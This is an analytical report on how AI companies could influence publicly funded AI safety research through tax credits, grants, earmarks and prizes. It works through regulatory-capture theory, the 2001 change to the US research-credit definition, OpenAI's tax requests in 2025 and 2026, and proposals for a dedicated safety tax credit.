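# Industry influence over publicly funded AI safety research: tax credits, earmarked and competitive grants, and prizes

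## How tax credits, grants and prizes work, and who decides what in each

AI safety research is meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for ways to read what goes on inside them, and trying to keep them under human control. Researchers disagree about where it ends and ordinary product development begins. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them), do a good deal of it. Universities, non-profit institutes and government laboratories also do it, and many of them depend on public money.

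A government that wants more safety research can cut taxes for companies that do it, give researchers grants before they start, or offer a prize for a stated result. Frontier developers have reasons to care which work the government funds, because independent researchers may find faults in their products or supply arguments for binding rules, and a subsidy may cover testing the developers would have done anyway. Developers' leverage, meaning their power to change what publicly funded safety work gets done, who does it or how it is judged, depends partly on the instrument, because different people make the main choices under each one.

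### Four ways to pay for one project

Suppose that the US Congress wants a reliable method for detecting when an AI model deceives its user.

With a research tax credit, companies choose their own projects, so no official has to find anyone to do the work. The main US credit, in Section 41 of the tax code, lets a company subtract from its tax bill a percentage of its research spending above a base amount. Congress defines eligible research in the statute, and the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fill in the detail by regulation. After spending its own money, the company adds up the spending it believes meets the definition (its qualified research expenses) and claims the credit on its tax return. The IRS may question the claim later if it audits the return. The existing credit has no separate category for safety, so a developer building a deception detector would claim for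 it on the same terms as for any other software. A credit for safety research alone would need a new definition of eligible research.

With a competitive grant, an agency such as the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the research in American universities, publishes a call for proposals on a topic such as deception in AI models. Researchers apply, outside reviewers rank the applications, and agency officials decide which to fund. The agency pays before or during the work, checks progress through reports, and can stop later instalments. Agencies also take advice on research priorities from panels of outside experts before they publish a call.

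An earmark gives money to a named recipient without a competition. A member of Congress asks the appropriations committees, which draft the annual spending bills, to fund a particular recipient, such as a university in the member's district. If the bill passes with the item in it, the agency pays that recipient. The House now calls these items community project funding, and the Senate calls them congressionally directed spending. A soft earmark names a field but no recipient. For example, a committee report might tell the agency to give priority to research on deception in language models, and the agency would then run its usual competition within that field.

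The sponsor of a prize announces a target, a test and a sum of money. Teams work at their own expense, and the sponsor pays whoever best meets the criteria. Prizes are much older than the other instruments, and *governing innovation prizes* (2014), an essay on the law blog Balkinization, cites the British crown's offer for a method of finding longitude at sea. Prizes played a secondary role for most of the twentieth century. Federal agencies turned to them under the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, while private bodies such as the X Prize Foundation ran other large prizes, including a $10 million automotive prize named for the insurer Progressive.

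*Prizes vs Patents*, a web summary of the literature, describes the basic distinction the economist Brian Wright drew in 1983 between prizes, which pay for a specified output, and grants and research contracts, which pay for inputs. A tax credit also pays for inputs, but the company chooses them. If the deception detector fails, the company still gets its credit and the university keeps its grant, but the prize sponsor owes nothing.

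### The four decisions

Whether the money comes through a tax credit, a grant or a prize, someone has to decide what counts as safety research, who can receive it, who judges the work, and who can see and reverse these decisions.

| Decision | Tax credit | Earmark | Competitive grant | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as safety research | Congress, the Treasury and the IRS define it; each company applies the definition to its own projects | The legislator who requests the money | The agency that writes the call, often on a panel's advice | The sponsor that writes the criteria |
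| Who may receive payment | Any company with qualifying spending | The legislator and the appropriations committees choose | Agency officials choose among eligible applicants | The sponsor sets the entry rules; the results pick the winner |
| Who judges the work | The company, then an IRS examiner if there is an audit | Usually nobody in advance; the agency monitors spending | Outside reviewers, then agency officials | Judges, or a fixed test |
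| Who can see and reverse the choice | The IRS and the courts, behind taxpayer confidentiality | Congress, with the recipient's name in public | The agency and its auditors, with awards in public | The sponsor, with criteria and winner in public |

A company that wants to steer grants has to persuade officials or reviewers again in each round, unless it can change the programme's priorities. But if it gets a tax credit's definition of eligible research changed, it benefits every year until Congress or the Treasury changes it back. The definition also determines how much room companies have for relabelling, which means reporting ordinary or existing work as the kind that earns the subsidy. In 2001, the Treasury backed away from a stricter definition of research after companies objected.

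Grants are also easier for the public to check than tax credits. Anyone can look up who won a federal grant and compare the winners with the call for proposals. But tax returns are confidential, so an outsider who suspects that a developer has claimed a safety credit for routine product testing will usually have no list of projects to check.

### Lobbying, influence and capture

If a developer's staff meet agency officials and ask for a call for proposals on deception in AI models, that is lobbying, even if the agency does nothing in response. If the agency then issues a call it would not otherwise have issued, the developer has had influence. This influence may be welcome, since the developer probably knows more than the officials about how deception shows up in practice. Capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in public decisions away from the public interest and towards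 its own. A programme would be captured if developers had got it to fund, year after year, the questions they find convenient and to pass over those that might embarrass them.

Most writing on capture concerns regulation, so the idea has to be widened slightly to cover subsidies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study of technology regulation, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". That includes tax credits and grant programmes. But under so broad a definition, any effect counts as capture, including that of the helpful advice in the example above.

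The modern argument goes back to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in a 1971 article that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. An essay published fifty years later in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives this sentence as the main example. Later writers made the article the founding text on "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

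Stigler also advised inferring a law's purpose from its effects, by looking carefully at who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, regard this method as the root of much bad scholarship. They repeat a warning from the economist Roger Noll that every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. The warning applies even more to a subsidy, whose purpose is to give money to particular people. If frontier developers collected most of a safety credit, that would show very little about its purpose, since a credit for research spending goes mostly to whoever spends the most on research.

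Carpenter and Moss ask for more. Their definition has four working parts: policy must move consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest, towards the industry's interest, and by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore

- state what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
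- show that the industry acted, meaning to bring the shift about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss use an 1892 letter to show the difference between suspecting capture and proving it. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator, because it would eventually adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records one interested observer's prediction and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

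Capture also varies in degree. In weak capture, special interests reduce what the public gains from a policy, but the public still does better than it would with no policy. In strong capture, the public would do better if the government abolished or replaced the policy. The distinction depends on the policy's effect on the public, not on anyone's motives. A safety credit drafted entirely by developers would therefore be weakly captured at worst, if it still bought useful safety research worth more than the credit cost. A credit might be strongly captured if it paid only for work already under way and gave the companies a public seal of approval for it.

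Applying the test to research money raises difficulties. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the public interest can be inferred from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works tolerably well for a grant programme, because one can compare what the agency funds with what Congress told it to fund. For a tax credit, however, companies may have changed the statute itself, and anyone applying the test would then mistake a captured definition for the public interest.

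Carpenter and Moss's demand for proof of intent is also harder to meet for tax credits than for grants, because grants produce calls, panel lists and award notices, while tax credits produce confidential returns. They accept that their test will miss some real cases of capture, and they think false findings of capture are far more common. But the test is more likely to miss capture in tax credits, so if investigators find none there, that may partly be because nobody outside the IRS can see the returns.

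### What two studies of AI policy recorded

Direct evidence about AI is recent and mostly concerns regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. These figures measure attempts to influence policy, so to learn about influence itself, the team conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke with two current or former congressional staff, five academics and researchers, six people in American civil society, and four policy specialists in Europe and Britain. The interviewer asked about the public's interest in AI regulation and about companies' aims, then showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can affect policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

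Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, companies' control of information in nine, and their social or intellectual standing with policymakers in seven. Agenda-setting means steering what policymakers discuss and how they measure it. One expert described workshops at which companies framed the discussion of which AI harms are important. Another complained that companies promote measures of harm that leave out most of the problem. Anyone writing the definition in a safety tax credit or the criteria for a prize would also have to decide which harms are important and how to measure them.

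As examples of academic capture, the experts described companies funding university laboratories and academics depending on companies for the computing power that large models require. A former congressional staffer added that companies can back people who already agree with them, so they need not pay anyone to change their mind. A grant reviewer chosen from such a field could be honest and still share the industry's view of what is worth studying. The interviews also covered government officials, since companies have helped pay for technically trained staff in government posts that had no public funding.

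Most of the 17 experts did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of capture, and they count influence as capture only when it leads to an outcome against the public interest. The sample was not random, and the team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each count is the number of interviews in which the expert treated a channel as important after seeing it on a list. It does not measure how often companies use the channel or whether it works. The interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, and the team did not ask how companies affect the division of research money. The remedies they propose include independent funding for people who study AI outside the industry.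 Public research money could provide this, as long as developers do not steer that money too.

News reports supplied the material for Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups, running from lobbying and private meetings to the funding of research and education, and looked for them in 100 articles. They found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. (The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* page, the team's own summary, describes all 100 as published around those events, but in the paper this is true only of the Reuters set.)

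Lobbying appears in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it oversees, appears in 24% and 5%. The team deliberately chose forum articles about capture, so the gap is no surprise, but it means the headline total depends heavily on how the team gathered its articles. Annotators also found the categories hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and at first they marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, overlapped partly in 44 and agreed on none in 35. They then discussed the disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on.

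Birhane and colleagues call the industry's power over policy an emergency, but they write that they did not try to quantify how much capture occurs or determine what causes it. An "instance" in their count is a reported tactic or argument, such as a company complaining of unfair rules. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that may be a reason to investigate, but a finding of capture would also require evidence that a policy changed and that the company caused the change. News coverage of summits is also a poor source on influence over research money, because the press seldom reports changes to Treasury regulations or to the membership of review panels. Like the interviews, the articles do not measure how industry pressure affected research funding.

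### Three claims about which instrument is safest

Without direct measurements, people tend to argue from how each instrument works, and they disagree about which one best resists industry pressure. They take most of their premises from research on innovation policy, which mainly compares how much innovation each instrument produces for the money. An instrument's efficiency may not indicate how well it resists industry pressure, so that inference needs testing.

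On one view, tax credits are the least exposed to industry influence because no official picks winners, so companies have no programme manager or review panel to influence. Someone still has to define what counts as research, however. The nearest academic support for this view comes from legal scholarship. *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2013) argues for using several instruments side by side, and suggests that tax credits may work best where innovators know things about their projects that the government does not and have limited access to outside capital. Frontier developers meet only the first condition. They know far more than any official about their own models, but firms that can pay for what one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called "billion-dollar training runs" are not short of investors.

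The case for competitive grants is that experts choose projects on merit. Hemel and Ouellette think grants may be best where the government has the advantage in evaluating projects. Whether it has that advantage in AI safety depends on whether it can find reviewers who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that make them. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, with few credible authorities who don't work for the industry or expect to. Expert choice has failed in other fields. Around 1970, for example, the sugar industry helped shape the priorities of a federal programme on tooth decay.

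Supporters of prizes argue that because the sponsor sets a public target in advance, a well-connected team that misses it gets nothing. Scholars of prizes are less sure that a fixed target is necessary. The legal scholar Abramowicz proposes rewarding companies that reduce the monopoly effects of their patents, and would give the awarding agency wide discretion long after the companies have acted. He argues that even an agency that distributed the money badly would not harm incentives, provided that nobody could predict its biases and companies could trade their rights to future prizes. In AI safety, one bias would be easy to predict, because a test that requires access to the largest models favours those who own them.

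Setting the size of the reward is a further problem. According to Roin, in *Intellectual Property versus Prizes*, the long debate over prizes and patents usually comes down to whether a government can work out what an innovation is worth when no market has revealed its value to consumers. Much safety research has no such market, because most of the people it protects would not be the ones buying it. A sponsor would have to ask experts what a deception detector is worth and how to tell a good one from a bad one, and many of those experts work for frontier developers. A company whose advice shaped the test for judging entries would then benefit from the rule that nobody may change the test once the contest has opened.

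## How companies have changed the definition of research in the US tax credit

A company can increase its research credit by doing more research or by persuading someone in government to count more of its existing work as research. In 2001 companies got more of their work counted without Congress changing the law.

Congress created the credit in 1981 because it feared the American economy was falling behind those of Japan and West Germany, according to *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, an article in The Tax Adviser by tax specialists at the accounting firm KPMG. A company can claim the credit only if the work meets the definition of qualified research and the spending meets the definition of a covered expense.

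### The tests for research and the kinds of expense

Tax advisers usually count four tests for qualified research in Section 41, and a project has to pass them all:

- The costs must be research costs in the general sense of the tax code, which means that the company is trying to discover information that would remove uncertainty about developing or improving a product.
- The information must be technological. The experiments have to rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science, so designing a new kind of annuity does not qualify.
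- The company must intend to use the information in a new or improved "business component", such as a product, a process or a piece of software.
- Substantially all of the activities must belong to a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Treasury regulations define "substantially all" as at least 80% of the research activities, normally measured by cost, for each business component separately. If a developer spends $10 million on research for a deception detector, at least $8 million must go to activities that are part of the experimentation.

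Congress also listed work that never qualifies. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2001), a notice of proposed rules, gives examples such as efficiency surveys, market research, routine data collection, quality-control testing, and research into style, taste or seasonal design. The exclusion of routine testing could affect AI developers, because running a standard set of safety checks on each new model looks much like quality control. Inventing a new check looks more like an experiment.

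Congress excluded software that a company writes mainly for its own internal use from the credit, but let the Treasury make exceptions. Under the rules of January 2001, such software qualified only if it was innovative, involved significant economic risk and was not commercially available. Software for use in qualified research did not have to meet these extra conditions. A developer's in-house detector might therefore face a stricter test if it monitored office systems than if it was used in experiments on new models.

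The credit covers employees' wages, supplies, some payments to outside contractors and, under certain conditions, computer rental. OpenAI now wants the Treasury to change those conditions. Because the credit leaves out some research costs, a company can gain from a wider list of covered expenses even if the definition of research stays the same.

### Who can change the definition

Only Congress can rewrite the statute, so a company that wants new wording needs majorities in both houses and, normally, the president's signature. Most of the disputed wording dates from the Tax Reform Act of 1986. At hearings in 1984, members of Congress and Treasury officials had complained about claims from fast-food restaurants, fashion designers and hair stylists. Congressional committees then reported that companies had applied the credit "too broadly" and that many claimants were not in high-technology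 industries. The Act added the requirements for technological information and a process of experimentation.

The Treasury and the IRS interpret those phrases by regulation. They publish a proposal, take written comments, often hold a hearing, and then publish final rules with their reasons. Anyone may comment, but the companies that claim the research credit, and the accountants and lawyers who advise them, have the most reason to read a proposal about it.

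Companies can also suggest subjects for the list of planned guidance that the Treasury and the IRS draw up each year. The IRS's criteria in its 2026–27 invitation for suggestions included whether a suggestion relates to recent legislation and whether it involves regulations that taxpayers had identified as ones that might fall under Executive Order 14219, a 2025 order telling agencies to look for rules to repeal or change.

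Officials can issue a notice much faster than a regulation. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, wrote to the Treasury one September asking for relief in how research spending counts under the corporate minimum tax, a separate tax on the profits large companies report to shareholders. The following February, the IRS issued a notice that took up the suggestion, according to Thomson Reuters' *How the Latest CAMT Guidance Impacts the R&E Deduction*. Other trade groups had raised the same problem, so the council's letter may not have been decisive.

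The IRS also decides what a company must disclose when it claims the research credit. In 2023 it proposed a more detailed version of Form 6765, the form for these claims. The Tax Executives Institute, an association of in-house corporate tax staff, accepted that a particular group of claims, often on amended returns, had put a heavy burden on the IRS, but objected to imposing the extra requirements on original returns (TEI, 2023). An examiner with less information will question fewer claims, which can loosen the definition in practice without a change in its wording.

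In an audit, an IRS examiner applies the regulations to the company's projects. The company can contest the result within the IRS and then in court, where a judge may reject the examiner's reading of a regulation or the regulation itself. Outsiders generally have no standing to challenge someone else's tax bill, so hardly anyone can sue over a rule that is too generous.

### The discovery test

On 3 January 2001, after a proposal in 1998 and a public hearing in 1999, the Treasury and the IRS published final regulations (T.D. 8930). Under these rules, research qualified only if the company was trying to add to or improve on the "common knowledge of skilled professionals" in its field of science or engineering, a requirement that became known as the discovery test. A company that had received a patent on the component (other than a design patent) passed automatically.

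Suppose a developer spends six months trying to make a published method for detecting deception work on its own model. The engineers do not know at the start whether they will succeed. If specialists elsewhere already know how to do it, the project would have failed the discovery test because it adds nothing to the field's common knowledge. Without that test, the project could qualify if the information available to the company did not establish how to build the detector.

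Companies strongly criticised the rules, and on 31 January the Treasury and the IRS announced in Notice 2001-19 that they would review them. They invited comments on all of T.D. 8930, particularly its requirement that companies document their research. George W. Bush had succeeded Bill Clinton as president in the four weeks since the rules were published.

New proposals without the discovery test appeared on 26 December 2001. The IRS said that it would generally not challenge tax returns that followed the proposals, so companies could use the looser definition about two years before it became final.

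Companies argued, partly from the text, that the word "discovering" in Section 41 did not have to mean anything more than Section 174, the provision on deducting research costs, already required. Section 41 incorporates Section 174, whose regulations required activities "intended to discover information". The Treasury had adopted that phrase after Congress wrote similar words into Section 41. Companies also argued that Congress had meant in 1986 to exclude the restaurants and hair stylists, and that requiring the information to be technological was enough to do that.

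The test was also difficult for both taxpayers and the IRS to apply, according to the Treasury Department's December 2001 press release *Treasury Issues Research Credit Regulations*, which called the test the greatest single source of controversy between them. An examiner might have to establish what skilled professionals had commonly known several years earlier, in a field where companies keep much of their work secret. A company deciding whether to claim the credit would have had the same difficulty.

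But the test had support in the same legislative history. Congress had complained that the credit was too broad and had asked for research undertaken to discover information. A footnote to the 1986 conference report uses language close to the test's, giving research "intended to expand or refine existing principles of computer science" as an example of work that may qualify. In 1998 a federal appeals court had also read "discovering" strictly, in *United Stationers v. United States*, when it refused the credit to an office-supplies wholesaler that had adapted software for its own use.

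There is also an economic argument for limiting the credit to research that seeks knowledge new to a whole field. The public gains more from such knowledge than from knowledge new to one company, because others can build on it. A credit for knowledge that is new only to the company will pay several companies to solve the same problem. It also makes it easier to relabel ordinary work as research, because a company can nearly always find something it did not know at the start of a project.

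The Treasury sided with the companies. In its notice, the IRS treated the footnote as one clear example of qualifying research rather than a general rule, and concluded that the 1986 Act was meant to separate technological research from other kinds. In the press release, Paul O'Neill, the new Treasury secretary, gave a more openly political reason. He spoke of encouraging growth, investment and jobs, and said that dropping the test would make it easier for businesses to qualify.

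The discovery test got most of the attention, but companies also won changes to the rules on experimentation and record-keeping. The final regulations, T.D. 9104, appeared in the Federal Register on 2 January 2004, and their preamble describes these changes from the first proposal onward.

| Version | Process of experimentation | Records specific to the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, December 1998 | Four compulsory steps, including a scientific experiment | The company must record the experiment's results |
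| Final rules, January 2001 | The four steps become optional; the company must evaluate more than one alternative, and uncertainty about design alone is not enough | The company must document the research at the time |
| Proposal, December 2001 | One alternative can be enough, and uncertainty about design can count; there is no experimentation if the answer is "readily discernible and applicable" at the start | None |
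| Final rules, January 2004 | The company must identify an uncertainty and at least one alternative, and evaluate it; the "readily discernible" exclusion goes | None |

Most of these changes followed complaints. Commenters said that four compulsory steps did not suit commercial and industrial research, and the Treasury made them optional. Others objected that the phrase "readily discernible and applicable" was so subjective that the IRS might use it to revive the discovery test. The Treasury removed this exclusion, explaining that its new wording made it unnecessary.

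The Treasury tightened the definition somewhat in 2004. One commenter had warned that the December 2001 proposal seemed to cover every design cost, since nobody is sure of the right design at the start. The Treasury was concerned that companies were giving too little weight to the requirement of experimentation, so it wrote into the final rules that uncertainty alone does not make a project an experiment, even if the project succeeds. A company has to show that it evaluated alternatives to resolve the uncertainty.

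The evidence meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture. Policy moved towards the companies' position several times, companies had asked for the changes, and officials cited their comments as reasons. The change of administration makes their influence harder to measure, because the new Treasury might have been receptive with much less pressure. It is also unclear whether the public lost by the change, which depends on how much additional research the looser definition produced, how much revenue it cost, and how much everyone would have spent on disputes about common knowledge under the stricter one. I would claim no more than well-documented influence on a question where the companies had a respectable legal argument.

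### OpenAI and the rule on rented computers

In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to update the rule on rented computers. Andrew Leahey, who teaches tax law at Drexel University, supported the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026).

The rule is older than commercial cloud computing. The original credit could cover rent for any personal property that a company used in research. In 1986 Congress cut this back to computers, which were then large and expensive, because it wanted to help small businesses that could not afford their own. It also gave the Treasury explicit authority to decide which payments qualify. The Treasury used this authority in 1989 to set three conditions:

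- Someone other than the company must own and operate the computer.
- The computer must be off the company's premises.
- The company must not be its "primary user".

According to Leahey, the Treasury wanted to stop companies from moving their own equipment off-site and renting it back to themselves. A company that was the primary user of a machine might effectively be its owner. When many customers shared one mainframe, a genuine customer would rarely have been the primary user.

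A company that trains large AI models often reserves part of a data centre for its exclusive use, for security or to guarantee performance. Whether the rent qualifies may then depend on what counts as "the computer", which Section 41 does not define. The regulation does not define "primary" either. The Tax Adviser suggests that it might reasonably mean more than half of the use, then asks how a cloud customer could find out how much of a given server's time it had used.

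Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 specialised chips for six months, taking up a fifth of the capacity of a provider's data centre. Whether the rent can qualify depends on what counts as the computer. If each server counts as a computer, the developer is the only user of every server it rents, and none of the rent qualifies. If the whole data centre counts as one computer, the developer uses only a fifth of it, and the rent may qualify.

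Leahey proposes a safe harbour (a set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them) based on who really owns the equipment. The Treasury would presume that a company is buying a service if the provider owns the machines, runs and maintains them, keeps them off the customer's premises and bears the burdens of ownership. The IRS could rebut the presumption and deny the credit if, for instance, the customer bore the risk of the hardware losing value or had routed its own equipment through a provider that did little else. Leahey would treat the availability of similar capacity to unrelated customers as good but not conclusive evidence of a real service.

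This seems a better test than counting hours of use, but it would be hard to apply to the largest AI contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote a letter to OpenAI listing its commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and $300 billion from Oracle. She also noted that the chipmaker Nvidia had promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, largely funding OpenAI's purchase of Nvidia's computing power. If a customer has promised to pay for machines during most of their useful life, it may bear much of the risk that they become obsolete, even though the provider owns them. An IRS examiner would have to decide how the test applies from contracts that the public cannot see.

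Even a small part of such contracts would be enough for a large claim. Rent for computers that serve ordinary ChatGPT users would not count, because the computers must be used for qualified research. Under the simpler of the credit's two main formulas, which pays 14% of spending above a base, each further $1 billion of qualifying rent could add up to $140 million to that year's credit. A company that owed too little tax to use the full credit would have to carry the unused part forward to later years.

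Writers at KPMG also want reform, on broader grounds. They point out that neither the statute nor its legislative history refers to where a computer is or who owns it, and they argue that the right to use computers naturally extends to software, which would bring in another large class of spending. Their firm advises companies on tax, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their description of the practical problems matches Leahey's. They also mention that small businesses had difficulty affording computers in 1986, but the aim of helping such businesses does little to support OpenAI's claim. A start-up that rents a few servers for a month is much closer to the customer Congress had in mind, and it may have less trouble with the primary-user condition because it is less likely to reserve machines for itself.

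A wider rule would let developers claim the credit for large safety experiments, such as training a model to deceive in order to test whether a detector catches it. They could also claim it, on the same terms, for training a more capable model, if that work met the tests for research. University laboratories would gain nothing directly, since universities generally pay no income tax on their research.

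When KPMG wrote in June 2026, the 1989 condition still stood and the Treasury had never proposed a replacement. The IRS's June 2025 audit guide only repeats the statute on this point. For now, a developer with reserved capacity has to choose its own definition of a computer and be ready to defend it in an audit. The Treasury dealt with a similar problem in 2025, when it issued final rules on where income from cloud transactions arises for tax purposes. In those rules, it looked at the substance of each transaction. It could do the same here without going back to Congress, because Congress gave it this authority in 1986.

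### The larger request, which needs Congress

OpenAI had made a more ambitious tax request in October 2025. Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and asked the office to work with Congress on widening the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. The credit pays part of the cost of building semiconductor factories. Lehane wanted it to also cover the chip industry's suppliers, electrical grid components, AI server production, and AI data centres. He argued that this would lower the cost of capital and draw in private investment.

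The chips tax credit's rate was 35%, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks US to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* gives 25%, the rate Congress set when it created the credit in 2022. Congress raised the rate in the tax law of July 2025. At 35%, the owner of a data centre with $1 billion of eligible costs would receive a credit of $350 million.

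This is a subsidy for buildings and equipment, so claimants would not have to show that any research took place. It would still lower the cost of computing for frontier developers. If OpenAI obtained both changes, a provider could in principle claim one credit for building a data centre, and OpenAI could claim the other for renting it.

Leahey opposed this request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), though he later supported the one on rented computers. He objected that the public would pay for speculative, proprietary infrastructure, on top of the property-tax relief, cheap land and discounted electricity that states and towns already offer data centres. If Congress granted a subsidy, he wanted companies to report their energy use and emissions, share revenue with local communities and repay the money if promised jobs did not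 appear. At a minimum, he wanted them to disclose every overlapping state and local tax deal.

His two positions are consistent. In June 2026 he asked whether an existing research credit should cover a modern way of buying an input to research. In November 2025 the question was whether a credit for chip factories should pay for another industry's buildings, and he saw no enforceable public benefit in return.

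Senator Warren also objected publicly, citing Lehane's letter in her own letter to OpenAI. The company had published its request, and the press reported it within two weeks. Congress would have to pass a law before any data centre could claim the credit, which gives opponents further chances to stop the change or attach conditions. The Treasury could act on rented computers without a vote in Congress. It would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments, but the people most likely to comment are those who expect to claim.

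### What tax lobbying has returned

The most quoted estimate of the return on tax lobbying is about $220 for each dollar spent. It comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), a study of a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004. For a limited time, American multinationals could bring home profits they had kept abroad and pay 5.25% tax on them instead of the usual 35%. The researchers compared companies' disclosures about the money they brought home with their spending on lobbying. Companies that lobbied for the holiday had spent roughly $280 million on lobbying and saved more than $60 billion in tax.

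That figure attributes the entire saving to lobbying, but any company with eligible foreign profits could use the holiday, and hundreds did so, whether or not they had lobbied. The companies with the most money abroad had the most to gain, which helps explain why those that lobbied saved so much. The return on lobbying depends on how much the campaign raised the chance that Congress would pass the law. An increase of ten percentage points would give an expected return of $22 per dollar, which is still very high. The figure also comes from a campaign that succeeded, and a company that lobbies for a tax break it never gets has a return of zero.

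In *Lobbying and Taxes*, Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) followed many companies over several years rather than relying on one successful law. They compared each company's lobbying spending with its effective tax rate (tax as a share of profits) the following year. For the average company that lobbied, a 1% increase in lobbying spending was associated with an effective rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. This cannot hold for large increases, because even at the lower figure, a company paying 35% could eliminate its tax bill by raising its lobbying budget by about 70%.

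Comparing lobbying with the following year's tax rate helps to establish which came first, but companies still choose when to lobby. A company that plans a large research programme may hire lobbyists to protect its tax breaks, and its tax rate will then fall because of the research spending, even if the lobbyists achieve nothing. Lobbying disclosures also do not divide a company's spending precisely among issues, so some of the money will have gone on matters unrelated to tax.

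Neither study looked at lobbying over the definition of research in Treasury regulations, where the sums may be quite different. Commenting on a proposed rule costs far less than a campaign in Congress, but a favourable rule usually benefits every claimant, including those that contributed nothing, so most companies have a reason to leave the lobbying to a trade association. But a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts could gain enough from one change to the rule on rented computers to justify paying for the lobbying alone.

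## What would count as safety research under a dedicated tax credit

A tax credit limited to safety research would have to distinguish work that makes an AI model safer from work that makes it sell better, and companies would gain by counting commercial spending as safety research. The two main proposals leave much of the definition to the Treasury.

### A 25% credit for eight kinds of research

In March 2025, Axios reported that an advocacy group was about to push Republicans to include an AI tax incentive in that year's budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The group expected lawmakers to accept an incentive more readily than a rule, because Republicans had almost no interest in regulating the industry.

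The proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, is a short memo. It offers companies a 25% credit for spending in eight areas: AI governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment (getting AI systems to follow human values), transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. To claim the credit, a company would have to

- spend more on these areas than it did the year before;
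- publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them;
- maintain a public "responsible scaling policy", a document on how it assesses risks, protects its systems and responds to incidents.

The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit. They could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission when setting definitions, but the memo does not require this. The credit would expire after ten years, so Congress would have to review it before renewal.

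The group argues that commercial pressure leads companies to neglect safety. Its main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on the risks of very advanced AI but disbanded the team within a year.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explanation on the group's website, restricts the credit to developers of frontier models. It calls the approach to eligible research "expansive", and some of the categories are very broad. Research on "effective human-AI interaction paradigms" could include much of the design work on a chatbot. The memo defines fairness research as finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes, while Haykel defines it as ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits. A company that wanted its product to work as well in Portuguese as in English could more easily claim the credit under Haykel's definition.

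Large developers could easily meet the policy requirement. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish such documents, so the condition would mainly affect companies that do not. Unprofitable developers could not use an ordinary credit straight away, so Haykel suggests that Congress could let companies transfer or trade the credit, or make it refundable, so that the Treasury would pay it in cash. A refundable credit would be close to a grant, but without a call for proposals or a review panel.

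### A credit on the model of orphan drugs

In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a larger package: a credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a mechanism for taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work. They estimate that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety.

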